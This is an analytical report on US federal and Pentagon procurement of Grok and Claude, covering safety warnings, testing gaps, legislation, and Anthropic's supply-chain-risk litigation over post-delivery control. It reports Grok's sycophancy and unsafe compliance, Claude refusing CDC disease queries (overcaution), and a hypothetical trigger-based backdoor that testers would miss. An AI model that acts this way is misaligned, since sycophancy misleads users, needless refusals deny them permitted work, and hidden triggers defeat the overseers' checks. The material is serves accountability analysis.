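In early July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network, including praise for Adolf Hitler. Someone had apparently added an instruction to its system prompt, the standing text a model receives with each request, telling it to "not shy away" from certain claims, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* (2025). xAI later removed the instruction and apologised. On 14 July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

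The Pentagon had received a warning about Grok months earlier. In November 2024 the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reviewed several language models and concluded that Grok had security problems that others, including Claude, did not. The review is classified and is publicly known only through people who described it to The Wall Street Journal for *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). They also said that CDAO had declined to use Grok under President Biden. Officials there had found the model's training data hard to trace, thought its safeguards were weak and believed xAI had done too little red-teaming (attacking its own system to find faults).

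GSA hesitated for longer. It was close to a deal with xAI but backed out after the Hitler posts, according to a Wired report summarised in The Independent's *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*. Wired then obtained an email in which Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing service, told staff to put Grok back on the agency's schedule, its catalogue for federal buyers, "ASAP per the WH [White House]", as Landymore recounted for the news site Futurism. On 25 September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any agency could have Grok 4 for 42 cents until March 2027.

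On 23 February 2026, Axios reported that xAI and the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems, where Claude had been the only model available. News' *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) attributes the account to one defense official. xAI had accepted the "any lawful use" term that Anthropic was refusing.

Four days later the Journal published the warnings. GSA testers had concluded that Grok 4 fell short of the "safety and alignment expectations" for general use by federal agencies, as quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk's Grok faces scrutiny from federal agencies amid Pentagon-Anthropic standoff*. The testers called it sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with its user, and easily corrupted by biased data. At the Pentagon, Matthew Johnson's responsible AI team had sent memos up the chain of command questioning whether Grok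 met government standards. Johnson resigned in mid-February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. His only response to reporters was to point them to a post praising his team.

Musk and xAI did not answer the Journal's questions, but an xAI executive reportedly told Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that the company was working on the safety problems. Ed Forst, the head of GSA, had also taken concerns to the White House, according to Dnes.bg's *Grok на Мъск ще бъде използван от Пентагона въпреки опасенията за безопасността*, a Bulgarian summary of the Journal's reporting. Gruenbaum reassured Wiles that the government's version of Grok was separate from the public one. He said publicly that GSA had evaluated Grok rigorously, followed its procedures and would keep it on the schedule. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean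 Parnell, said the department was excited to have xAI on board. The evidence for the GSA warning is better than for the NSA's, because the Journal quoted directly from the GSA report and neither Gruenbaum nor Parnell disputed the findings in these statements.

In a 15 March letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon had tested Grok at all, and whether it had required fixes for the problems the GSA and NSA found. Warren, a Democrat, asked for answers by 30 March, but none appears to be public. In May, SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, and seven other companies signed agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. Grok reached GenAI.mil, the AI portal for the Pentagon's whole workforce, on 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

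### Two GSA verdicts on one model

Five months before the Journal's article, GSA's data office had decided that the same model, Grok 4, could be used within the guidelines of the agency's AI safety team. An official told FedScoop that the safety team had first tried to reproduce the July behaviour in Grok 3 and Grok 4, looked for its cause and tested for systematic bias.

Both verdicts could be right. The September team mainly wanted to know whether the Hitler posts would happen again, and permission to use a model within guidelines is narrower than a finding that it suits general federal use. The later testers wrote that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", which presumably means that Grok complied too readily with requests when no additional filters or instructions restrained it.

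Gruenbaum's point about a separate government version therefore has some merit, since extra filters might well have stopped many of the unsafe replies. But to rely on that point, an agency would need test results for that version in the set-up its staff would use, and GSA has not published any. Filters would also do little about Grok's reported vulnerability to biased data. If an agency connects a model to its own documents and some of them are slanted, the model can retrieve the slanted material through an ordinary search, and its reply may contain nothing that looks unsafe.

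GSA also runs USAi, a site where federal staff can try out models before their agencies buy them. GSA runs three evaluations on each model before listing it, covering safety, answer quality and resistance to attack, according to FedScoop's *USAi tool lets agencies test for AI biases, GSA official says* (2025). In February 2026 the site displayed xAI's logo but did not offer Grok, largely because of safety concerns, even though GSA was offering the model to agencies for 42 cents.

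GSA leaves the decision to each customer agency. David Shive, its chief information officer, said each agency had an obligation to vet models and decide what level of risk was acceptable. USAi is designed so that GSA cannot see the usage data it collects for other agencies, so GSA may know how a model behaved in testing but not in use. Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants Grok barred from federal use, argues that agencies have less freedom to choose because White House budget office guidance requires them to stop using unsafe and untrustworthy AI.

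### Who answers for a fault the buyer tolerated

A buyer that accepts a product despite a known defect mostly gives up its own claims. Suppose an Army engineer wrongly calculates that a road bridge can carry a tank transporter and asks Grok to check the figures. Grok agrees with them, as a sycophantic model tends to. The bridge collapses and injures a motorist underneath.

The Army would probably recover nothing from xAI for the bridge. The commercial clause excludes consequential damages, which would normally include the price of a bridge. If the Army had bought Grok through the GSA deal, the largest possible refund would be 42 cents. Grok's readiness to agree may not breach a contract that set no limit on it. The Army also could not easily call the fault latent, because GSA's testers found it, which is good evidence that a reasonable inspection would have. Under the commercial clause, the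 time for complaining may have started when the Pentagon learned of the problem.

xAI's $200 million award may not contain these clauses. The Pentagon described OpenAI's award as an "other transaction agreement", a kind of contract outside the FAR, and xAI's is probably the same. If so, the meaning of acceptance depends on the negotiated text, which is not public.

The motorist is in a different position because they accepted nothing. In ordinary product law, someone who uses a product despite knowing about a defect may lose a claim for their own injuries, but that rule does not apply to bystanders. xAI could argue that the real cause was the Army's decision to keep using a model it knew was faulty. Courts tend to reject that argument when the supplier could foresee the decision, and xAI had good reason to expect its customer to use the model. However, some states let a jury assign part of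 the blame to a party that is not being sued, which could reduce what xAI pays.

The Boyle defense would help xAI only in part. The company would have little trouble meeting the duty to disclose dangers, at least for faults the responsible officials already knew about. But it would still have to show that officials approved reasonably precise specifications, and Grok was on general sale before the Pentagon ordered it. The Pentagon tolerated Grok's readiness to agree, which supports the defense much less than a request for it would, particularly since Hencely.

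Like the farmer injured by the shell, the motorist could also sue the United States over the engineer's carelessness, but probably not over the decision to adopt Grok. The warnings would help prove carelessness only if the engineer had seen them. Johnson's memos went up the chain of command, and it is hard to blame a user for ignoring a document addressed to more senior officials. An on-screen notice that Grok tends to agree with its user would have protected the motorist better than any of the memos, and would have made the engineer's mistake harder to excuse.

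Knowledge of a risk matters most for public accountability, because officials who were warned cannot claim they didn't know. It can still be hard to identify which official accepted the risk. Before a system runs on a Pentagon network, a senior official normally signs an authorization to operate, a formal decision that security risks such as break-ins and leaks are acceptable. The authorization does not certify that the model's answers are right, and nobody has to sign an equivalent document about those.

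### Who tests AI at the Pentagon

No single office tests every model the Pentagon uses. CDAO buys commercial models for the whole department and also housed Johnson's responsible AI team. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, oversees trials in which ordinary troops use equipment under realistic conditions. It reports to both Congress and the Secretary. Its legal powers are strongest over major weapons programmes, so a chatbot subscription can easily fall outside its work. The Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test organisations, and the NSA can review security, as it did in 2024.

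In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, to save an estimated $300 million a year. Johnson, whose team had written the Grok memos, resigned the following February. By then CDAO had a new head, Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran recruited from the private sector. Hegseth gave Stanley 30 days to define measures of how fast the department deploys AI, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

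Testing language models takes a lot of people. If a grader needs five minutes for each of the 30,000 answers in the earlier example of invented citations, one test takes 2,500 hours, or a month's work for about 16 people. If four developers each released a new model every two months, checking for this one kind of fault would permanently occupy 32 people, more than two-thirds of the operational test office's staff. Automatic graders would reduce the work, but someone would have to check the graders too.

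### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set its speed targets in a strategy memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January. CDAO must arrange with developers for the department to get their latest models within 30 days of public release, and developers' ability to meet that deadline becomes "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. CDAO must also track deployment speed for seven flagship projects, including GenAI.mil and a project to use AI agents in planning, from whole campaigns down to individual strikes. Continued funding for the projects will depend largely on how much they are used and how they affect missions.

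Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to be eliminated, along with authorizations to operate, contracting rules and limits on data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. In principle, it could waive the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for realistic testing, because the directive is internal policy. Hegseth also wanted faster reciprocity for authorizations, in which one part of the department relies on another's approval. The official who puts a model to use may then rely on a risk assessment made for a different purpose.

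In the memorandum's best-known sentence, Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. Researchers use the word to mean how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. GSA's testers, who wrote of "safety and alignment expectations", seem to have meant much the same.

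There is a reasonable argument for this view. An older model is not necessarily safer, since new models often fix known faults, and UK AISI needed hours rather than minutes to find a universal jailbreak in a later generation. An adversary that deploys faster could also kill people whom careful testing would not save. But Hegseth did not estimate either risk or distinguish a model that drafts travel orders from one that helps choose targets. A single rule for both is hard to defend, because delaying the travel model by a month does little harm, while a fault in the targeting model could kill the wrong people.

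The 30-day target has also been hard to meet, even with efforts to remove the obstacles. In January, Hegseth announced the plan to bring Grok onto the department's networks, and Grok joined GenAI.mil more than seven months later.

The memorandum gave more weight to one kind of testing, for "model objectivity", which Hegseth connected with truthful answers free of ideological tuning. CDAO had 90 days to set benchmarks for it, and these too became a primary criterion for buying models. Hegseth was blunter in a speech that month, promising that the Pentagon's AI "will not be woke", according to NPR's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). If GSA's testers were right that Grok is sycophantic and easily corrupted by biased data, it should do badly on a fair test of objectivity.

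The memorandum probably strengthens the government's protection from lawsuits, because it records a policy judgment at the highest level to accept some risk for the sake of speed. It protects suppliers much less, since a general tolerance of imperfect alignment does not show that any official considered a particular fault. A supplier accused under the False Claims Act of hiding an alignment problem might still cite the memorandum to argue that the department would have bought the model anyway. That argument would be weak if the contract set a standard for the behaviour in question and officials had enforced it.

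### Section 1533

Congress had required a more orderly approach three weeks earlier. Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, orders the Pentagon to set up a team to write one assessment framework for all the AI models it uses (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and rules on documenting how a model was developed. It must also let the Pentagon use other agencies' assessments, so a GSA report on Grok could count in future.

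| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name the offices that lead on each type of AI use |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Close the team and pass its duties to another office |

The Secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced whether it set up the team by June.

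A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or the department's own administration, and would cause serious harm if its security, or that of a system it affects, were breached. GenAI.mil, which is meant for about three million people, would easily have enough users. A Grok system that forty analysts use on a classified network to help choose targets might not, although mistakes there could do far more damage than an office assistant's.

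The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive section 1533 because it is a statute. But the section does not bar the Pentagon from using a model before assessing it, or require it to withdraw one that performs badly. The deadline for assessing major systems falls nearly two years after the agreement on classified use of Grok. The head of CDAO leads the team, so the office that must deliver new models within 30 days also writes the tests for them. That may make the tests more practical, but an official with monthly speed targets has an obvious reason to keep them short.

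Congress was stricter about where models come from than about how they perform on tests. Section 1532 of the same act bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and certain other foreign sources, though it allows case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. No comparable rule bars an American model for failing a test.

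### The bill on models already in use

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, both on the Armed Services Committee, introduced a bill on 29 September 2026 that would make suppliers report more after the sale. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, S. 5601, would cover companies that hold or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill could therefore cover an integrator that builds on Grok as well as xAI. Whether xAI's own award counts could depend on whether the $100 million refers to a contract's maximum value or to money actually committed.

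Covered companies would describe how they vet staff, who can access their models' weights and how they guard against theft and tampering. They would also report past cases of models evading safeguards or taking unprompted autonomous action. They would submit this information with a bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate. According to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026), companies would have to report an incident posing an acute national security risk, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours, and a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of realising that it was material. The Secretary would pass the 72-hour notices to the armed services committees within another seven days.

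The notification rules grew out of Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, a June bill that would also have required a senior official to confirm testing before the most sensitive uses. The new bill focuses on espionage and sabotage. Banks told Vincent that the bill would give the Pentagon the visibility it needs to stop insider threats.

The bill would give the Pentagon more information about the developer, but it would not tell the developer more about how its model behaves in Pentagon use. If Grok flatters an analyst on a classified network, xAI will normally not know, so it could report only what it had learned from its own tests and other customers. The 90-day certifications would carry some legal weight, because a company that knowingly signed a false one could face a claim under the False Claims Act.

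As of mid-October, S. 5601 was with the Senate Armed Services Committee. The House included a different measure in its defense authorization bill for 2027, which it passed by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July. The measure would create a Pentagon programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days before the House vote, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate's version of the defense bill over its cost and the president's military actions involving Iran. An early House draft of the programme included protected disclosures for service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*. Those protections would have been useful to a team in Johnson's position.

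All these measures would give officials more warnings but would not require them to act on them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a stricter rule in May 2026, under which companies could not win government contracts unless their most advanced models had passed a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. But a developer that passed could then argue in court that the government had cleared its model, an argument that CAISI's voluntary tests do not support.

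## Claude on classified networks: what the developer could see and change

Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced an unusually detailed public account of what a developer can see and change once its model runs on classified networks. The dispute arose because Anthropic rejected an "any lawful use" term, which would have removed its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In early March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk, which allows the government to exclude a supplier from its systems and contracts on security grounds. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different statutes, as the next section explains. Both had to consider whether Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already delivered.

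The firmest evidence is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. Summary judgment decides a case without a trial when the parties do not dispute any fact that matters, so Lin did not inspect any system. Most of the technical facts come from sworn statements by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. Both had an interest in the outcome, but the Pentagon, which controlled the systems and had good reason to contradict them, offered no contrary evidence and relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own arguments.

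Some further claims come only from Anthropic, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which it filed on 22 April in the other case. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had ordered both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, or through updates.

### From training to approval

US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude through the data-analysis company Palantir in November 2024, according to Lin's earlier ruling, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, Anthropic's set of models for national security customers, through platforms that Anthropic's partners run.

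Anthropic has three ways of limiting what people do with Claude, and two of them are much weaker in the government version.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Makes the model follow human values and intentions more reliably | Also prepares the model to work with classified material, which commercial Claude may refuse |
| Monitoring | Detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores for prompts, but cannot block anything |
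| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard restrictions | Fewer restrictions, with offensive cyber operations allowed but mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare banned |

When Anthropic finishes training a model, it supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, the company that holds the main contract, and has no further role in deployment. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model's security and run their own evaluations before the Pentagon approves it for operations. They repeat this for every new Claude model.

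The evaluators give the model prompts that resemble the work the Pentagon intends to use it for. They compare its answers with model baselines (reference results for judging a new model) and with answers from people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these evaluations, but it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Suppose the Pentagon wants Claude Gov to summarise intercepted messages. Evaluators might give it 500 messages that analysts have already summarised, and count the important facts missing from each set of summaries. If the new model misses 12 facts, compared with 20 for the previous model and 9 for the analysts, an official has to decide whether 12 is good enough. The Pentagon does not appear to have published its actual test sizes, results or pass marks.

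This kind of test is much more informative for a buyer than CAISI's would be, because it covers the buyer's own tasks and includes a human comparison. But it covers only the uses officials foresaw. If analysts later ask the same model to choose which messages deserve a reply, the summary test is weak evidence of how well it will do.

In June 2025 Claude also received authorizations to handle sensitive but unclassified government data in the cloud. Separately, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. These approvals showed that officials at the Pentagon and other agencies trusted Anthropic and its cloud arrangements with sensitive information, but they did not concern the quality of Claude's answers.

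### What Anthropic lost at handover

After delivery, Anthropic could not read the Pentagon's prompts or see the risk scores that the monitoring safeguard recorded. It also could not alter the model or shut it down. Lin found all of this undisputed.

To fix a fault in Claude, Anthropic would have to train a new model and replace the old one completely, whereas a conventional software company can often send its customer a small patch. The Pentagon would test the replacement and decide when to install it.

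Access to the risk scores probably would not have shown Anthropic most of Claude's errors. The scores rate prompts, presumably for signs of misuse, and most errors follow innocent prompts. If an analyst asked Claude to translate a message and Claude got a map reference wrong, the request would probably receive a low score. Someone would have to check the translation against the original to find the mistake.

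Anthropic's platform partners had accepted its usage policy, but only as a contractual promise. If a military unit had used Claude for a banned purpose, Anthropic would have found out only if somebody told it. It could then have complained, gone to court or declined to renew a contract, but it could not have blocked further prompts.

Anthropic's lawyers say that Claude has no back door and that Anthropic's staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify a running model. They also say the company cannot operate or access any probes, which are tools that read a model's internal activity, or other monitoring systems. These claims fit the facts Lin found undisputed. However, the lawyers describe only "existing arrangements", so a different contract could give a developer more access.

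### The Pentagon's technical objections

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wrote the four-page risk memorandum behind the designation while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration to Lin's court on 17 March, he said Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to do something like this before or during an operation.

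Michael dropped that claim a week later in his next declaration, which discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Because the government offered no evidence, Lin treated it as having conceded that the fear of interference during an operation was unfounded.

Michael also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. Anthropic rebutted this by pointing out that a deployed model does not learn and that the company cannot feed it anything. But a model with fixed weights can still give worse answers as the conditions it is used in change. If an adversary introduces a new drone after Claude's training ends, Claude may mistake it for an older one. The Pentagon could detect this decline by repeating its evaluations with recent material, but Anthropic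 could not see it.

Cleared engineers were another possible route into a deployed model. Michael raised this possibility in a later declaration, which Anthropic's lawyers quote in their brief. Some Anthropic staff hold Top Secret clearances, so the Pentagon can let them work on its systems. The lawyers replied that these engineers would have access only if the Pentagon granted it, and would work under its oversight. That reasonably answers the fear of sabotage, but it also narrows the claim that Anthropic has no access, since the Pentagon can grant it.

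An engineer on site who knows the model well might also recognise a fault that an analyst would miss. The FDA did not have that option with Elsa, since Anthropic's staff reportedly lacked the clearances to work there. Even with a cleared engineer, secrecy rules might stop them from describing a fault to the colleagues who could fix it.

Michael called Claude a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. His point about opacity held up, but it applies to every developer. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao also called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. By then, its case against Anthropic in particular rested mostly on whether it could trust the company. Its lawyer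 told the appeals court that there was a real prospect of "new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The Pentagon's best argument was that Anthropic can influence a model before delivery. Anthropic chooses the training data and decides which behaviour to reward, and its lawyers accept that it has this influence until the Pentagon deploys the model. They reply that the Pentagon tests every model before deploying it. The strength of that reply depends on what Anthropic might have put into the model.

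Tests are good at finding refusals. If Claude Gov refused 1% of questions about choosing targets, 1,000 random questions of that kind would have about a 0.004% chance of producing no refusals. But a saboteur could train a model to give false answers only when a prompt contains a particular place name, and testers who never typed that name would miss the sabotage even after a million prompts. The Pentagon could have argued this, but Lin noted that it offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted vulnerability. The Pentagon also had no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would plant one.

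The appeals court was more receptive to the general point. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, it held that training restrictions into Claude could count as manipulating the model, whatever Anthropic's motive. The ruling concerns what the Pentagon may exclude and does not contradict Lin's account of what Anthropic could do after delivery.

Each new version gives the developer another chance to influence the model. The government's lawyers eventually made this their main argument and warned of a "poisoned" update. Lin correctly answered that the Pentagon controls when it deploys a future model, but refusing an update also means going without its fixes. Because Anthropic replaces the whole model, a customer that needs one fault fixed must accept every other change in the new version. The customer cannot compare the two sets of weights line by line, as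 a programmer would with ordinary code. Hegseth's 30-day target for new models would leave testers little time to look for those other changes.

Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He says Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic's lawyers say it offered contract language giving up any veto. Michael's complaint makes sense as an objection to the contract, because a commander who honoured the contract might have to wait for an answer during a fight. But it doesn't show that Anthropic had technical control, since Claude would have kept running whether or not anyone called.

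### The refusals at the CDC

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using a commercial Claude model rather than Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its requests. Lin did not describe the requests. Disease specialists have good reasons to ask about dangerous microbes, but a model built for the public may treat such questions as a sign of bad intent.

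When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with partner companies and the government so that the CDC could use the model for its work. Anthropic says it acted promptly. In an email to the Pentagon from December 2025 or later, it described the problem as "almost resolved", so the repair may have taken some time. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited the incident against Anthropic. Lin found no sign in the record that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or was unhappy with the repair.

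This fault was probably fairly easy to deal with because users could see that Claude had refused and complain about it, and because Anthropic and its partners could presumably still change how the commercial model behaved for the CDC. If Claude had given a believable but wrong incubation period for a disease, the staff might never have noticed, leaving Anthropic with nothing to investigate.

The same refusal on a classified network would be harder to fix. An analyst would have to report it to the contractor or to a Pentagon office, which would have to tell Anthropic. The question might be secret, so Anthropic might learn only that Claude had refused "something about explosives". The contractor could try new instructions, but if the refusal came from training and the instructions did not help, Anthropic would have to train a new model, and the Pentagon would have to test it.

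### The question after the Venezuela raid

In January 2026 US special operations forces used Claude during a raid in Venezuela that captured President Nicolás Maduro, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. eWeek reported that Anthropic's executives learned afterwards how the military had used the model, and then set their limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But Lin found that the Pentagon's usage policy had always contained both bans, and that the two sides had been discussing the "any lawful use" term since the previous autumn.

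Michael described what is probably the same episode to Lin's court, although her order does not name the operation. He said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not identify, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, raising it with a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational support software. It is unclear whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, or thought the use was illegal or immoral. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

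Lin found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so its executives had to rely on what others told them. Asking a contractor was a natural choice, because Anthropic's terms of use were with its platform partners. In his memorandum, Michael referred to Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor" and said it clearly permitted the use.

Michael nevertheless listed the question among his reasons for calling Anthropic a threat. His concern has some merit, since a supplier asking other companies about a secret raid could expose information about it. But a developer that cannot see its model in use will probably ask fewer questions if asking could get it excluded, and it will then learn less about how the model performs. The Pentagon could protect both its secrets and its access to the developer's knowledge by naming a cleared official to take such questions.

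### What Anthropic could detect, report and repair

Anthropic could detect faults only outside the Pentagon's networks, in its own testing or through other customers. Suppose commercial users report that Claude sometimes drops a digit when it converts map coordinates. Claude Gov is trained differently and might not have the same fault, but Anthropic could check by running the same conversions on the copies of Claude Gov it presumably keeps.

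If Claude Gov dropped digits from coordinates, it would be reasonable to expect Anthropic to warn both the prime contractor and the Pentagon, in as much detail as the Boyle defense probably requires. Anthropic would not know how many wrong coordinates Claude had already produced, or whether anyone had acted on them. Only someone with the prompts and outputs could check, so the duty to search past work would fall on the Pentagon or its contractor.

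The contractor or the Pentagon could also make the quickest repair. The contractor could have ordinary software convert the coordinates, or the Pentagon could stop using Claude for that task. Anthropic could train a better model but could not install it or recall the old one.

The designation made repair even harder. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. If Anthropic had found the coordinate fault that summer, it could have sent a warning and offered a replacement, but the Pentagon would have had to accept a new model from a company it had labelled a security risk. Any copy still in use would probably have had the fault until someone removed that copy.

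Anthropic had less excuse for faults it could have found before delivery. It trained the model and knew Pentagon staff would rely on it. It had also told the Pentagon that it based its usage limits on its knowledge of how its models fail. A developer that knows enough about those failures to rule out some uses should be able to describe the failures that matter for the uses it allows.

The Pentagon could help Anthropic find other faults without revealing secrets. A report might give only the model version, the type of task, the kind of error and how often it occurred, such as 14 wrong coordinates in 2,000 conversions. Anthropic could then try to reproduce the fault with invented coordinates on its own copy. If it could not, the cause might be the contractor's instructions or connected data, which Anthropic would not have.

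No court has had to decide who would pay if a wrong coordinate killed someone. Where Claude reached the Pentagon through a prime contractor, the Pentagon would probably claim first against that contractor, which might then claim against Anthropic under terms that are not public. An injured outsider, like the farmer hurt by the shell, would need the logs if they sued Anthropic. The Pentagon could refuse to release them on secrecy grounds, and Anthropic would have no copies.

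## Two courts on whether the developer still controls a delivered model

The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges reached opposite results, though neither relied on the idea that the company could access a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network. Judge Lin in California asked whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage its model and saw no reason to think so. The D.C. Circuit thought it enough that Anthropic decides, in training, what each version of Claude will refuse to do.

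### How a contract dispute became a security designation

The dispute over the "any lawful use" term began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining usage restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Amodei explained both bans in emails to Michael. Anthropic did not think Claude could carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The argument about warfare resembles a manufacturer's warning that a product is unfit for a job, but the one about surveillance is partly a view of what the law should be, and a buyer has less reason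 to defer to a supplier on that.

Hegseth's January strategy memorandum had ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or the Pentagon might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

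Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth signed designations under two statutes. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

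| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
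| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade its function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate its function |
| Court and result | Federal district court in California, for Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, for the Pentagon by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

Lin provisionally blocked the California designation in March, and the administration then removed its supply chain risk labels from Anthropic, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The court did not rule on whether the designation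 was lawful.

### The California ruling

Lin held in August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which requires an adversary. She read it as covering covert acts and hacks, not a supplier's open position on contract terms. Congress had been worried about counterfeit or malicious code. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

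The government argued that Anthropic's hostile public statements, and its executive's question about a military operation, showed that the company might resort to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found nothing to support that inference. Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and the government had put nothing in the record to explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss drift or hidden biases. Lin added that many technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update, so this risk was not unique to Anthropic.

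The judge found that the government, which ran the Pentagon's tests and knew their limits, had not shown that they were inadequate. She did not find that the tests were good enough to catch a hidden fault. The government might do better in court with evidence of what its tests had missed, but it would still have to show that the supplier was an adversary.

Lin also found faults in how the Pentagon reached its decision. The statute requires the Secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the record contained only boilerplate statements on that point. Under the Pentagon's regulations, its under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

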